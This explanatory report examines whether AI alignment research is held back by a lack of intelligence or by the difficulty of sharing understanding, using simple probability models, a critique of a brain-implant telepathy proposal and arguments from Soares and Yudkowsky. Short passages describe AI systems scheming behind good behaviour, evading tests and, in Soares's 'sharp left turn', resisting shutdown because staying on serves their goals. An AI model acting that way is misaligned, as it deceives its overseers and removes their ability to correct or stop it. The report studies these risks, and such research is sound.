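# Is alignment research limited by intelligence or by the difficulty of sharing understanding?

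## The question, its terms and a simple model

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems, including ones more capable than people, that reliably do what their makers intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces concern about this problem at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Authors differ on what "intend" covers. The same paper repeats Gabriel's 2020 distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and a system could satisfy some of these while failing others.

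Much of the daily work is concrete. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists training from human feedback (people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they rate highly), robustness (good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs), interpretability (working out from a network's internals how it produces its outputs) and the evaluation of models already in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a priority list with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Its contributors already consider AI behaviour that undermines human control a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

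The hardest part of alignment concerns systems more capable than their overseers. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes the difficulty to a lack of ground truth, meaning a reliable way to find out whether an answer was right. A person has ground truth if they can read a record of what a model did and see whether anything was wrong. They can then correct the training and try again. This stops working when the system is smarter than the reader, because its actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch.

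There is no generally accepted method for aligning AI, and people who follow the field explain this in two ways. Some think no living person is intelligent enough to solve the problem. Others think current researchers are able enough, but progress stalls because deep understanding is hard to share.

The answer affects where money and careers should go. If alignment research lacks intelligence, the remedy is to raise human intelligence by biological or technical means, known as human intelligence amplification. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, collects literature on this, much of it about genetic methods (germline engineering, polygenic editing and embryo selection). If the main difficulty is sharing understanding, the remedies are better teaching, longer joint work and distillation, which is rewriting existing research so that others can understand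 it with less effort. A good textbook can be ready in two years, whereas an embryo chosen for high ability needs about twenty years to become a researcher.

### Terms

Reasoning ability here means how well one person can solve new, hard problems unaided. IQ and mathematics tests measure it imperfectly. "Unaided" is hard to define, since people bring what they gained from schooling and language to any test. *SRG 4*, a guide from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), reports that measured IQ rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that such gains come partly from culture, because a society that stores and spreads more knowledge makes its members better at solving problems. If they are right, some of what looks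 like raw ability comes from knowledge that other people passed on.

Understanding an idea means grasping it well enough to use, extend and criticise it, not just repeat it. People use much of their technology without this understanding. Muthukrishna and Henrich stress that people benefit from techniques they could not explain, and Henrich (2009), in *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, gives the example of a farmer whose neighbours see his high yields and copy several of his methods, including the useful one. They don't need to understand the method because they can see the harvest. Similarly, a developer can adopt a training technique for aligning today's models because it visibly improves their behaviour. But when people can no longer check a system, they can't see beforehand whether a technique works, so they have to understand the idea behind it well enough to judge the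 reasoning.

Transmission is the passing of understanding from one person to another by text, talk, joint work or any other channel. Fidelity is how much of the sender's understanding the receiver ends up with. LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) says that books, formal schooling and online courses raise fidelity. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's longer list, fidelity also depends on the difficulty of the task, the learner's ability to imagine what is in another person's mind, habits of copying, tolerance between people, and teaching. Fidelity is lower when an idea is harder or the learner is less able to follow it, so a gain in reasoning ability would probably improve transmission as well.

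The limiting factor is the input whose improvement would most increase progress if the others stayed the same. Identifying it from history alone is difficult. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the same reading group, PhilGoetz argued that the number of geniuses hardly matters to science. Europe in 1700 had under 200 million people and very few intellectuals, yet it had Newton. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He concluded that the limit is organisational, because research activity can grow but the recognition and spread of its results cannot. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on the material graphene, said his own simple experiment had used up the simple experiments, so each later one was much harder. Another pointed out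 that bureaucracy, overlooked talent and harder problems could each produce the same decline. PhilGoetz had not published his data, but even with the data, a decline in advances per scientist would show only that some input had become scarce relative to the task, not which input.

### One mind and many minds

Bostrom's book is mainly about machines, but his classification of superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human one) separates the ability of a single mind from that of a group. *Superintelligence 5* summarises his three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things no other animal can.

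People who think alignment needs more intelligence than anyone has are asking for higher-quality intelligence, while those who blame poor sharing of understanding are asking for a better-organised collective. Greater speed would be like giving existing researchers extra years.

According to Bostrom, a collective does best at tasks that divide into parts its members can complete in parallel. The reading-group guide adds that communication between the parts creates overhead that a single fast mind largely avoids. The answer therefore depends largely on whether alignment can be divided. Better organisation could be enough if someone can split alignment into a hundred questions of the kind that able people already answer. But if the solution requires one person to hold many interacting considerations in mind at once, a hundred well-connected people may do little better than the best of them.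 Nobody can settle this by inspecting the problem, because working out how to divide a problem is often most of the work of solving it. Bostrom also expected each form of superintelligence to be able to produce the others eventually. A well-organised community could find out how to raise individual ability, and more able individuals could invent better ways to organise. In that case, both approaches would lead to the same place given unlimited time, and the disagreement is about which to pursue first.

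Some proposals address both intelligence and the difficulty of sharing understanding. *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a post from 2026, complains that experts cannot copy their understanding into other people's heads and proposes implants that pass translated brain activity between people. Bostrom had doubted that such "downloading" was feasible, because each brain represents concepts in its own way and there is no common format. The post proposes a translating model that two people would train over months by talking while they send brain activity to each other. It candidly puts the chance that telepathy fails entirely at about 45%, but its optimism is otherwise based on thin data. As a commenter pointed out, one accuracy figure it cites came from an exercise in which subjects spoke one of about ten short phrases. The post classes the scheme as intelligence amplification, though what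 it would improve is how accurately people share their understanding.

### Versions of the two views

People who say that alignment research is limited by the difficulty of sharing understanding may mean different things. The strongest claim is that a solution already exists, in somebody's notes or in a little-read paper, and that the field has failed to recognise it. If so, searching for new solutions is wasted effort, and the useful work is to find the existing one and explain it.

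A more moderate claim is that the solution exists only in pieces, spread among several researchers. Nobody needs a great new insight, but somebody has to bring the pieces together. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, describe invention in general this way. They write that the key elements are typically in circulation already, "waiting for assembly", and point to the many things that several people invented independently, including calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. These cases are good evidence that timing and available parts matter. They are weaker evidence about an unsolved problem, because they include only problems that somebody solved. They don't show how often all the parts were in circulation and nobody could assemble them, or how often a part was missing.

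The most modest claim is that newcomers take years to relearn what others already know, and that the field loses those years. This claim assumes nothing about existing solutions. The telepathy post guesses at the size of the loss in mathematics. Its author would bet that, with a working telepathic link to a mathematician, most of modern algebraic topology would take a week to understand instead of a year. No such link exists, but most people who have learned a technical field will recognise the complaint.

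The view that intelligence is the limit has two versions, both stated in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the first version, nobody can find a solution. The page grants that alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable, but claims that people are nowhere close to a solution and that a problem can be too hard for even the best human scientists to solve, or to solve in time.

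It separately claims that people have not reached the level at which believing they have a solution correlates strongly with having one. Its example is the alchemists, who reliably confused feeling enlightened about turning lead into gold with knowing how to do it, though the two states of mind ought to be distinguishable. On this view, nobody can tell a real solution from a false one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a present-day example. Before a developer hands work to a new AI system, someone has to estimate the probability that the system is not scheming (hiding its own aims behind good behaviour). Several of the tasks involved in this estimate are hard to check, and the post calls them "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks".

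More candidate solutions would help if nobody can find a right one, but they help little if nobody can judge which are right. To the people involved, a failure of judgement also looks much like a failure of transmission. A researcher may be convinced that she has solved the problem and that her colleagues do not understand her. She may hold the neglected solution that the boldest transmission claim describes, or she may equally be the alchemist. She would feel just as certain in either case, and her colleagues cannot easily tell her which is true because, by assumption, they do not understand the idea.

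### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation makes it clearer what each side has to claim. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that N researchers work on alignment, that each finds a real solution with chance p, independently of the others, and that q is the chance that the field understands and adopts a solution once somebody has one. Then

chance of success = [1 − (1 − p)^N] × q

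One researcher fails with probability 1 − p and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The part in brackets is an old formula from the psychology of groups. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used it to reanalyse an experiment by Shaw, who had set puzzles to students working alone and in groups of four. On a river-crossing puzzle, 3 of 21 individuals and 3 of 5 groups succeeded. If a group succeeds whenever at least one member could have succeeded alone, groups of four such students should succeed about 46% of the time. The observed rate was 60%, but with only five groups, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The groups may therefore have done better simply because they had four people in them.

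Their formula contains no q. Lorge and Solomon did not expect that, in Shaw's groups, "an unable majority" would keep an able minority from the answer. That assumption is fair for a river-crossing puzzle, where anyone can replay the moves and see whether they work. People who blame transmission for slow progress in alignment are denying that the assumption holds in alignment research.

Henrich built a model with a similar split, in which people either invent a useful novelty themselves or learn it from others they observe. The model's probability of learning it combines the learner's ability, the nature of the novelty and the other person's willingness or ability to pass it on. Our q also combines these three factors, which causes problems later in this report.

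The table gives the chance of success with 1,000 researchers in three settings.

| Setting | As it stands | p doubled | q doubled | A finder is certain | q raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/100,000, q = 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| p = 1/1,000, q = 0.5 | 32% | 43% | 63% | 50% | 63% |
| p = 1/200, q = 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 99% |

If p is 1/100,000, a finder is very unlikely, and doubling either p or q doubles the result from 0.5% to 1%. If p is 1/200, the expected number of finders is five, and the chance of at least one is above 99%. Doubling p then adds almost nothing, while doubling q raises the result from 10% to 20%.

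In this model, a given percentage rise in q always increases the chance of success at least as much as the same percentage rise in p. A 1% rise in q increases it by 1% in every setting. A 1% rise in p increases it by nearly 1% when finders are very rare, by about 0.6% when the expected number of finders is one, and by about 0.03% when it is five. But q cannot exceed 1, which limits the gain from better transmission. In the setting with the rarest finders, perfect transmission would only double the chance of success to 1%, whereas certain discovery would raise it to 50%. So transmission is the only limit when discovery is nearly certain, and ability is the only limit when q is near 1. Between those extremes both matter, and which matters more depends on how far each could realistically be raised and what resources that would take.

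The claim that nobody can find a solution means that p is zero for everyone alive. The bracket is then zero, so neither recruitment nor good teaching changes anything. If p is above zero, the claim is much weaker, because doubling the number of researchers has almost exactly the same effect as doubling p. Anyone who says that alignment is too hard for present researchers should therefore say whether solving it is impossible for all of them or just unlikely for each.

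The claim that nobody can judge a solution also enters the model through q, which therefore combines failures of understanding with failures of judgement. Suppose that one real solution circulates with nine false ones that look equally good, and that the field adopts one of the ten. Then q is 0.1, as in the last row of the table, even if all ten are explained perfectly. Better textbooks would not raise q, but better judgement or a test that exposes the nine false solutions would. A low q is therefore not evidence by itself for the transmission view. One also has to know whether good ideas fail because people do not understand them, or because people understand all the competing ideas but cannot tell which is good.

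Slow relearning lowers p instead. If a researcher spends ten years on the problem and needs the first four to catch up, six remain for new work. Cutting the catch-up time to two years leaves eight. If the chance of a discovery is proportional to productive years, p rises by a third, which moves success in the first row of the table from 0.5% to about 0.66%. Better transmission therefore helps even where discovery is the main obstacle, though only modestly in this example.

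### Scattered pieces and rare people

The formula assumes that one person finds the whole solution. Lorge and Solomon also had a form of it that suits the scattered-pieces version, in which a puzzle has two stages and a group succeeds if it has at least one person for each stage, even when no member can do both. They guessed that 15% of people could do both stages, 15% only the first and 15% only the second. These guesses predict that 61% of groups succeed, close to the 60% in Shaw's data. This is a weak test because Lorge and Solomon picked the guesses to fit, but the model shows how a group can solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone.

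Their groups pooled the stages without loss, but in a research field each piece has to pass from one person to another. Suppose five people each hold one of the five pieces of a solution, a sixth person has to gather them all, and fidelity is the chance that a given piece arrives in usable form. At a fidelity of 0.5, all five arrive 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At 0.9, they all arrive 59% of the time, about nineteen times as often, though fidelity has not quite doubled. Repetition also helps. If each piece has two independent chances to get across at a fidelity of 0.5, it arrives with probability 0.75, and all five arrive 24% of the time. This is the strongest arithmetic for the view that sharing understanding is the limit, but it assumes that someone already has each piece, since higher fidelity can't supply a piece that nobody has.

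The number of people able to make a discovery can also rise steeply with intelligence. Suppose that ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that discovery needs a person 5 standard deviations above the mean, which would be an IQ of 175 on a scale with 15 points per standard deviation. About one person in 3.5 million meets that threshold, or some 2,300 among eight billion. If the whole distribution moves up by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 4 above the new mean, and about 250,000 people meet it, 110 times as many. The multiplier depends heavily on the threshold. At 2 standard deviations it is only 7. At 7 standard deviations, the expected number of capable people alive today is about 0.01, and after the shift it is about eight. This last case is a numerical version of the claim that nobody can find a solution, and in it no amount of teaching would substitute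 for the shift.

Doubling p is therefore a poor model of what enhancement might do. If the table's p of 1/100,000 is the chance that a given researcher clears the bar, the bar is about 4.3 standard deviations above the researchers' average. Raising all of them by one standard deviation would multiply p by about 55 and, with q unchanged, increase the chance of success from 0.5% to 21%.

This calculation depends on unverified assumptions. Tests cannot measure ability well at 5 standard deviations above average, because there are too few people at that level to calibrate them. The true distribution may have fatter or thinner tails than the bell curve, and a small difference in shape greatly changes the number of people that far above average. The calculation also assumes a sharp bar. If the chance of discovery rises gradually with ability, and if effort, background and luck also matter, the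 multiplier shrinks.

The model's assumption of independence is also doubtful, because researchers who read the same papers may share the same blind spots. If a thousand researchers amount to only fifty independent lines of thought, each with a 1/200 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 22%, compared with 99% for a thousand independent attempts. Muthukrishna and Henrich list variety in people's ideas and practices as one driver of innovation, alongside fidelity and contact between people, and note that the three affect one another. Teaching newcomers to alignment faster and better could therefore undermine its own benefits by giving them all the same blind spots.

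Finally, q covers adoption as well as understanding, and a developer can understand a safety method and still decline to use it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper about handing alignment research to AI systems, argues that institutions are the main obstacle to doing so. The Singapore Consensus reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, the methods had already been published, but developers lacked a reason to apply them.

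## The argument that present researchers are capable enough

People who think alignment already has enough talent rarely set out their whole case. As a short argument, it says:

1. The people now working on alignment could understand a solution, and between them they could find one.
2. What each of them understands reaches the others late, in part or not at all.
3. Better transmission would therefore add more to progress than higher reasoning ability would.

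Different people hold different parts of this argument. Soares, in his 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*, comes close to premise 1 when he calls alignment a normal scientific problem. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, in *Research Debt* (2017), make the claim in premise 2 about machine learning, describing the labour that every newcomer has to repeat because earlier researchers explained their results badly. *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy* makes the same complaint about science in general. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* rejects the assumption that alignment research will speed up as the AI systems doing it become more capable, an assumption some forecasters use to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. But it blames weak institutions, not poor explanation, for holding research back.

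None of these works claims that current researchers could find a solution together. Anyone who wants to conclude that they are capable enough has to add that claim and defend it.

The conclusion also needs more than the two premises. Even if understanding passes badly between researchers, better transmission would help most only if the loss is large compared with other obstacles and somebody can reduce it with reasonable effort. In a hospital where able doctors hand over their patients badly, most of those patients may still die because nobody has the right drug.

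### Understanding a solution and finding one

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most general defence of the idea that people could understand a solution. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a person can come to explain anything that can be explained. He draws on the theory of computing, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He holds that human thought is universal in a similar way. In his view, a much cleverer being would think faster and hold more in mind at once, but people could in principle follow any explanation it had, because they can make up the difference with paper, computers and years of work.

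The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Rats cannot grasp some things that monkeys can, and monkeys cannot grasp some things that people can. McGinn sees no reason to think humans are free of such limits. He thinks human minds are closed to the property of the brain that produces consciousness, although he takes it to be an ordinary part of nature.

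Deutsch can answer that rats and monkeys have no language or notation for building new concepts out of old ones, so they are poor evidence about creatures that do. McGinn's side can reply that a person can carry out a program without understanding it. For example, a clerk who works through a chess program by hand could beat a strong player without seeing why any of the moves were good.

Alignment researchers don't need to settle this dispute. McGinn's argument is about consciousness and is no reason to think that people are also incapable of understanding alignment. Deutsch's guarantee has no time limit, so an explanation that would take an able person 300 years to absorb is within human reach by his standard, but useless to anyone working today. Premise 1 requires that people as able as those now in the field could follow a solution after a few years of study.

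History gives that claim some support. Calculus once occupied Europe's best mathematicians, and ordinary seventeen-year-olds now learn it at school. Undergraduates learn quantum mechanics. Ideas once at the limit of human ability have repeatedly become teachable, although this record includes only the ideas that somebody found.

The fact that seventeen-year-olds can follow calculus gives much less support to the claim that present researchers could find a solution to alignment than to the claim that they could understand one. Most of those students would never have invented calculus. Factoring shows the gap more clearly. Anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding the factors of 8,051 takes longer. For well-chosen numbers of several hundred digits, a computer still multiplies the factors instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a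 practical amount of time. A solution to alignment could likewise be easy to follow once written down but nearly impossible to find.

Deutsch would probably reply that universal explainers create explanations as well as follow them. This is true in his theory, but again only without a deadline. In the simple model with p and q, his argument shows that p is above zero for everybody, but not that it is large enough for a thousand people to succeed in the time they have.

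### Soares on alignment as a normal problem

Many people believed Soares was pessimistic because he thought alignment was extraordinarily difficult technically. He wrote his remark to correct this belief, which he called "flatly false". He sees alignment as a problem of mastering a scientific field, as people have done many times before. Intelligence may be more complicated than physics, which would make the problem somewhat harder, but people can observe a working mind from the inside, which may make it somewhat easier.

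Soares added that people probably have to master the subject before they have spent much time working with generally intelligent machines, because he expects such machines to kill everyone by accident within a few years unless something prevents it. Physicists and chemists, by contrast, could make mistakes for centuries. He said that this complication alone did not destroy his hope.

He was pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on what he considers the central difficulty, that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish for descendants. When people became clever enough to understand this, they did not start pursuing descendants for their own sake, but continued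 to enjoy food and invented condoms.

Soares imagines a developer, "OpenMind", that trains its systems to follow goals stated in English, to let operators remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the developer concludes that alignment was easy. Then a system becomes able to master fields far outside its training, a change Soares calls the "sharp left turn". Its skill at reasoning carries over, because accurate reasoning is useful in every field and many kinds of training teach it, but its willingness to be shut down does not. No similar pressure favours that willingness, and a system pursuing almost any goal does better if it stays switched on.

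If Soares is right about this, his account only partly supports the claim that alignment research is limited by the difficulty of sharing understanding. His faith was in "the capacity of humanity to solve technical problems at this level of difficulty", and humanity is a much larger group than the people now working on alignment. He also thought the existing researchers were working on the wrong questions. If they all avoid the central problem, better sharing among them would only speed up their work on other questions.

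One could still call this a failure of transmission, arguing that Soares understood the central problem but failed to get it across. He did not expect most people to be convinced until it was too late. He also conceded, awkwardly for his theory, that most of the evidence he expected to get in advance was already available, so people who doubted him then would probably go on doubting. He had to rely on argument because he had no new experiment to point to.

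But the replies he reports come from people who seem to have understood him. Some told him that a government or large organisation would have a slightly weaker AI first, and would use it to keep any one system under control. Others said that natural selection is clumsy and a poor guide to what engineers would do, or that humans owe their advantage to culture, which AI developers already have. These are reasons for rejecting his idea, so clearer writing might sharpen the disagreement without ending it.

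An exchange under the post is better evidence for premise 2. In 2022, a reader who gave Soares a better than 10% chance of being right asked what to read first, what to read next and where the current research was, to find out whether they could contribute. The respondent recommended two introductory texts and mentioned Arbital, a website with much good material on alignment, but warned that it was not very organised and that a decent amount was still in draft. The respondent also expressed more confidence in the existing statements of the problem than in any attempts to solve it, which a better syllabus would not have changed.

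### A proposal to transmit understanding directly

If difficulty sharing understanding is the main obstacle, a technology that moved understanding from one brain to another should produce enormous gains. *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy* describes such a technology in enough detail to show what it would have to do.

The process starts with one person who has implants across the surface of the brain and wears a virtual-reality headset and a suit that produces sensations of touch. A model learns which brain activity goes with which stimulus, and how to produce activity that the person will experience as a given stimulus. It then learns to predict what the person is about to write or say, at first one second ahead and eventually ten seconds or more, so that it can detect a thought before the person puts it into words. The post allows a few months for this stage and describes it as the stage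 most likely to fail.

Two people are then ready to share a translator. Its design follows CLIP, an AI system that represents pictures and captions in a common format so that a picture and its description end up close together. The first messages are very imprecise, and the signal stays weak to reduce the risk of psychosis, so the two people also talk. In the post's example, the sender transmits the structure of paraxanthine and the receiver takes it for caffeine, a closely related molecule. They correct the mistake by talking, and after thousands of such corrections they become fluent in the new medium. After about four months, sharing an insight takes less effort than learning it alone. In the luckiest tenth of cases, the pair is better described after a year as one mind than as two.

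The post's author puts the chance that telepathy fails entirely at roughly 45%. The author is also about 75% confident of preventing immediate hallucinations and psychosis and, if that works, about 80% confident of avoiding a slower psychosis that the brain learns over time, so the chance of avoiding both is about 60%. Assuming the hardware exists, the author gives a group of ten implanted people about a 30% chance of carrying out a "pivotal act", an action large enough to end the period of acute danger from AI.

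A commenter, Ninety-Three, asked whether anyone had shown that a decoder can predict speech seconds ahead, since the post claimed to rely only on replicated methods. The author cited a study with 45% accuracy for prediction and 68% for decoding at the time of speech. Ninety-Three replied that the 68% came from the exercise with ten short phrases, and that it was unreasonable to extrapolate from this to decoding any new sentence from a brain and call that the pessimistic case. The author agreed, admitted misreading how the decoder worked, and promised to amend the post.

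The drop from 68% to 45% is also larger than it looks. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing perfectly among ten equally likely phrases gives 3.3 bits. If both percentages refer to that task, and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong phrases, 68% accuracy gives about 1.4 bits and 45% gives about 0.6, so predicting ahead would lose more than half the information.

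The author kept the main claim and cited a second study, in which an implant with 256 electrodes decoded the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. The decoder got 9.1% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8% wrong with 125,000, so a vocabulary 2,500 times larger multiplied the error rate by only 2.6. The author expects decoding thoughts that people have not yet put into words to scale worse, "but not extremely poorly", and sees no reason why a hundred times the resolution should give less than 95% accuracy.

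This inference is weak. English has about forty distinct speech sounds, and a larger vocabulary only adds new arrangements of them, so a decoder that recognises the sounds needs little more to recognise the words. Nobody knows of a similarly short alphabet for ideas. The author offers no measurement of how much worse the decoding of meaning would scale.

*Read-Only Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI) will have little use for real-time creative work*, a self-described speculative essay on Markus Strasser's website, gives a reason to expect worse. A decoder learns from examples of brain activity labeled with what the person was thinking. Labels are easy to get for the word "cat" or for middle C, since a person can say the word or hum the note, but hard to get for an imagined orchestral texture, which the person can't reproduce accurately enough to label. So the decoder learns best the thoughts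 that people can already express in other ways.

The essay covers only implants that read from the brain and explicitly excludes those that also write to it. The telepathy proposal's months of conversation are a partial answer, because the receiver can report what arrived and the sender can correct it. But they make these corrections in words, at least at first. That should work well for paraxanthine, since both people can look up the molecule, but less well for a researcher's sense that a certain approach to alignment will fail, if neither person can say what that sense consists of.

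### Whether the channel is too slow

The telepathy post opens with the complaint that speech and text are extremely inefficient. Estimates of how fast people speak and think give a rough check on whether speed is what makes understanding hard to share.

Christophe Coupé and colleagues, in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), estimated the information rate of speech in 17 languages. They recorded native speakers reading the same texts aloud, counted syllables per second, and multiplied by the average information in a syllable, given the syllable before it. Japanese speakers produce more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carries less information. The information rates were similar across the languages, at about 39 bits a second on average.

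In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour in general conveys about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. They found similar rates in memory contests and video games. The senses, by comparison, take in about a billion bits a second.

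The estimate of 39 bits a second for speech is higher than the general limit of 10 because the two estimates use different measures. Coupé and colleagues allowed for only one preceding syllable of context. A listener who has followed the whole sentence can guess much more of what comes next, and so learns less from each syllable. At one bit per character, someone who speaks 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits a second, close to the typist's rate.

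If 10 bits a second is a limit on thought itself, a faster connection between two brains would help little. Zheng and Meister draw this conclusion about brain implants and suggest a telephone would do as well. Strasser's site applies the same limit to implants that read brain activity, on the grounds that the signals that matter for a decision are slow no matter how early the device picks them up.

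Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), object that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does, such as the continuous and largely unconscious control of the body. A person who recovers from a stumble makes many precise adjustments in a fraction of a second, and a count of deliberate choices includes none of them. This matters for telepathy because a mathematician's grasp of a subject may depend on a lot of processing that she is not aware of. If so, there could be information for an implant to transmit that never passes through the slow channel. It is unknown whether another brain could use it.

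By a rough estimate, taking in the text is a small part of the year's study in the textbook example. Suppose that a book on algebraic topology has 500 pages of 3,000 characters each, and that each character carries one bit. At 10 bits a second, a reader would take in the book's 1.5 million bits in about 42 hours. If a year of study means 20 hours a week for 50 weeks, or 1,000 hours, that is about 4% of the work. Mathematical writing is less predictable than ordinary prose, but even at three bits per character the book would take 125 hours, or an eighth of the study time.

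On these invented but reasonable figures, an infinitely fast channel that changed nothing else would shorten the year by two to six weeks. Learners spend the rest of the time on exercises, mistakes, forgetting and rereading. Telepathy would have to remove nearly all of that too to cut the year to a week. It might remove some, because a mathematician who could see where a student had misunderstood could correct the error at once. A good tutor already does this to some extent by asking questions, and the gain comes from finding the error rather than from speed.

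So a slow channel is a poor explanation of why understanding spreads slowly. Premise 2 could still be true, because experts may be unable to put some of what they know into words (tacit knowledge), and learners may lack the background to use what they hear. Either problem would cause the same delay however fast the channel was.

### What brain-to-brain experiments have sent

Scientists have linked human brains, but at a level far below what the telepathy proposal needs. Scientific American's *Scientists Demonstrate Direct Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans* describes BrainNet, an experiment in which three people in separate rooms played a game similar to Tetris. Two senders could see whether a block had to be rotated to fill a gap. The receiver could not see the gap but had to decide whether to rotate the block.

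Each sender answered "rotate" or "don't rotate" by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different frequencies, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. A magnetic pulse to the receiver's head produced a brief flash in their vision if the answer was "rotate", and they saw no flash otherwise. The receiver considered both senders' answers and decided whether to rotate the block, and the team then had a second chance to improve the result. Five groups of three were right more than 80% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

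Each sender chose between two messages, so each message carried at most one bit. A final choice that is right 80% of the time provides about 0.3 bits of information on the correct answer. The flash meant "rotate" only because everyone had agreed on that beforehand, in ordinary language. BrainNet showed that a signal can get from one brain to another without speech or movement, but all three participants understood the game before it started.

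Animal experiments went further physically by using brain implants, but the animals did not share more with each other. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and his colleagues connected the brains of several rats through implanted electrodes, and the group routinely outperformed single rats at distinguishing two patterns of electrical stimulation. The result is impressive, but combining several noisy detectors usually works better than relying on one, even when no detector learns anything from the others. In a related experiment, three monkeys moved a cursor together through implants connected to one computer, but their brains were not directly linked to each other.

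The hardware is also very far from what telepathy would require. Scientific American mentions a 3,000-electrode implant announced by Elon Musk and a US defence research programme that aimed to reach a million nerve cells at once. The telepathy post assumes about a million times the resolution of a 256-electrode implant. That would be about 256 million channels, about 85,000 times as many as Musk's device has.

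BrainNet does offer some evidence about how people decide whom to believe. In some rounds the experimenters added noise to one sender's signal, so the receiver got conflicting advice. The receivers quickly worked out which sender was more accurate and followed that one. They could do so because all three players saw at the end of every round whether the block had fitted.

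## The argument that alignment needs more intelligence than anyone has

Soares wrote in 2022 that he trusted humanity to solve technical problems as hard as alignment. Three years later he and Yudkowsky wrote that people are nowhere close to solving it and could not reliably tell if they had. The two statements can both be true if the trouble lies in the deadline and the cost of mistakes. A problem that people could solve in a century of trial and error may be beyond them in twenty years without it. As a short argument, the case says:

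1. Trial and error cannot show whether a method will align a system more capable than people, because the first serious failure may be the last.
2. Somebody therefore has to work out the method by thinking, and has to know beforehand that it is right.
3. Nobody alive can do this in the time available.
4. People with higher reasoning ability could.

If all four claims are true, raising human intelligence would help more than anything that lets present researchers share what they know.

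Yudkowsky and Soares defend the whole argument on the If Anyone Builds It website. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), gives further reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He says he favours amplification partly because Yudkowsky does, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. John Wentworth thinks alignment has the wrong researchers, but his position is much milder.

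### Alchemists and Einstein

Alchemists mistook a feeling of enlightenment for knowledge. Scientists today make a similar mistake when they defend pet theories until experiments have refuted them repeatedly, and sometimes afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares blame a lack of care and self-awareness, which more able people might overcome.

Their example of what is possible is Albert Einstein. He worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, decades before anyone could put a clock in orbit and see it drift from clocks on the ground. He had some evidence, but far less than most scientists would have needed. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but would not be systematically overconfident.

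Both examples support the argument less than they seem to. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, so very high ability did not protect people from its errors. Alchemists also wrote in code and kept their recipes secret. Chemistry improved when people weighed what went into a reaction and what came out, and published the results for others to repeat. These changes improved feedback and the sharing of knowledge without requiring anyone to become more intelligent.

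Einstein took eight years to get from his first idea to the finished theory of general relativity. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to the geometry he needed. In 1913 they published a version with the wrong equations, and Einstein defended it for about two years, although it gave the wrong value for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. So even his belief that he had a solution was unreliable, and he reached the right one partly through a colleague's knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all this, since they are asking for people more capable than Einstein, but they would then have no example of the kind of judgement they want.

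A hypothetical example shows why that judgement would be valuable. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 solutions, 50 of them real, and expert reviewers accept 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. They accept 45 real solutions and 285 false ones, so only 14% of the accepted solutions are real. If they accepted just 1% of the false ones, 83% of the accepted solutions would be real.

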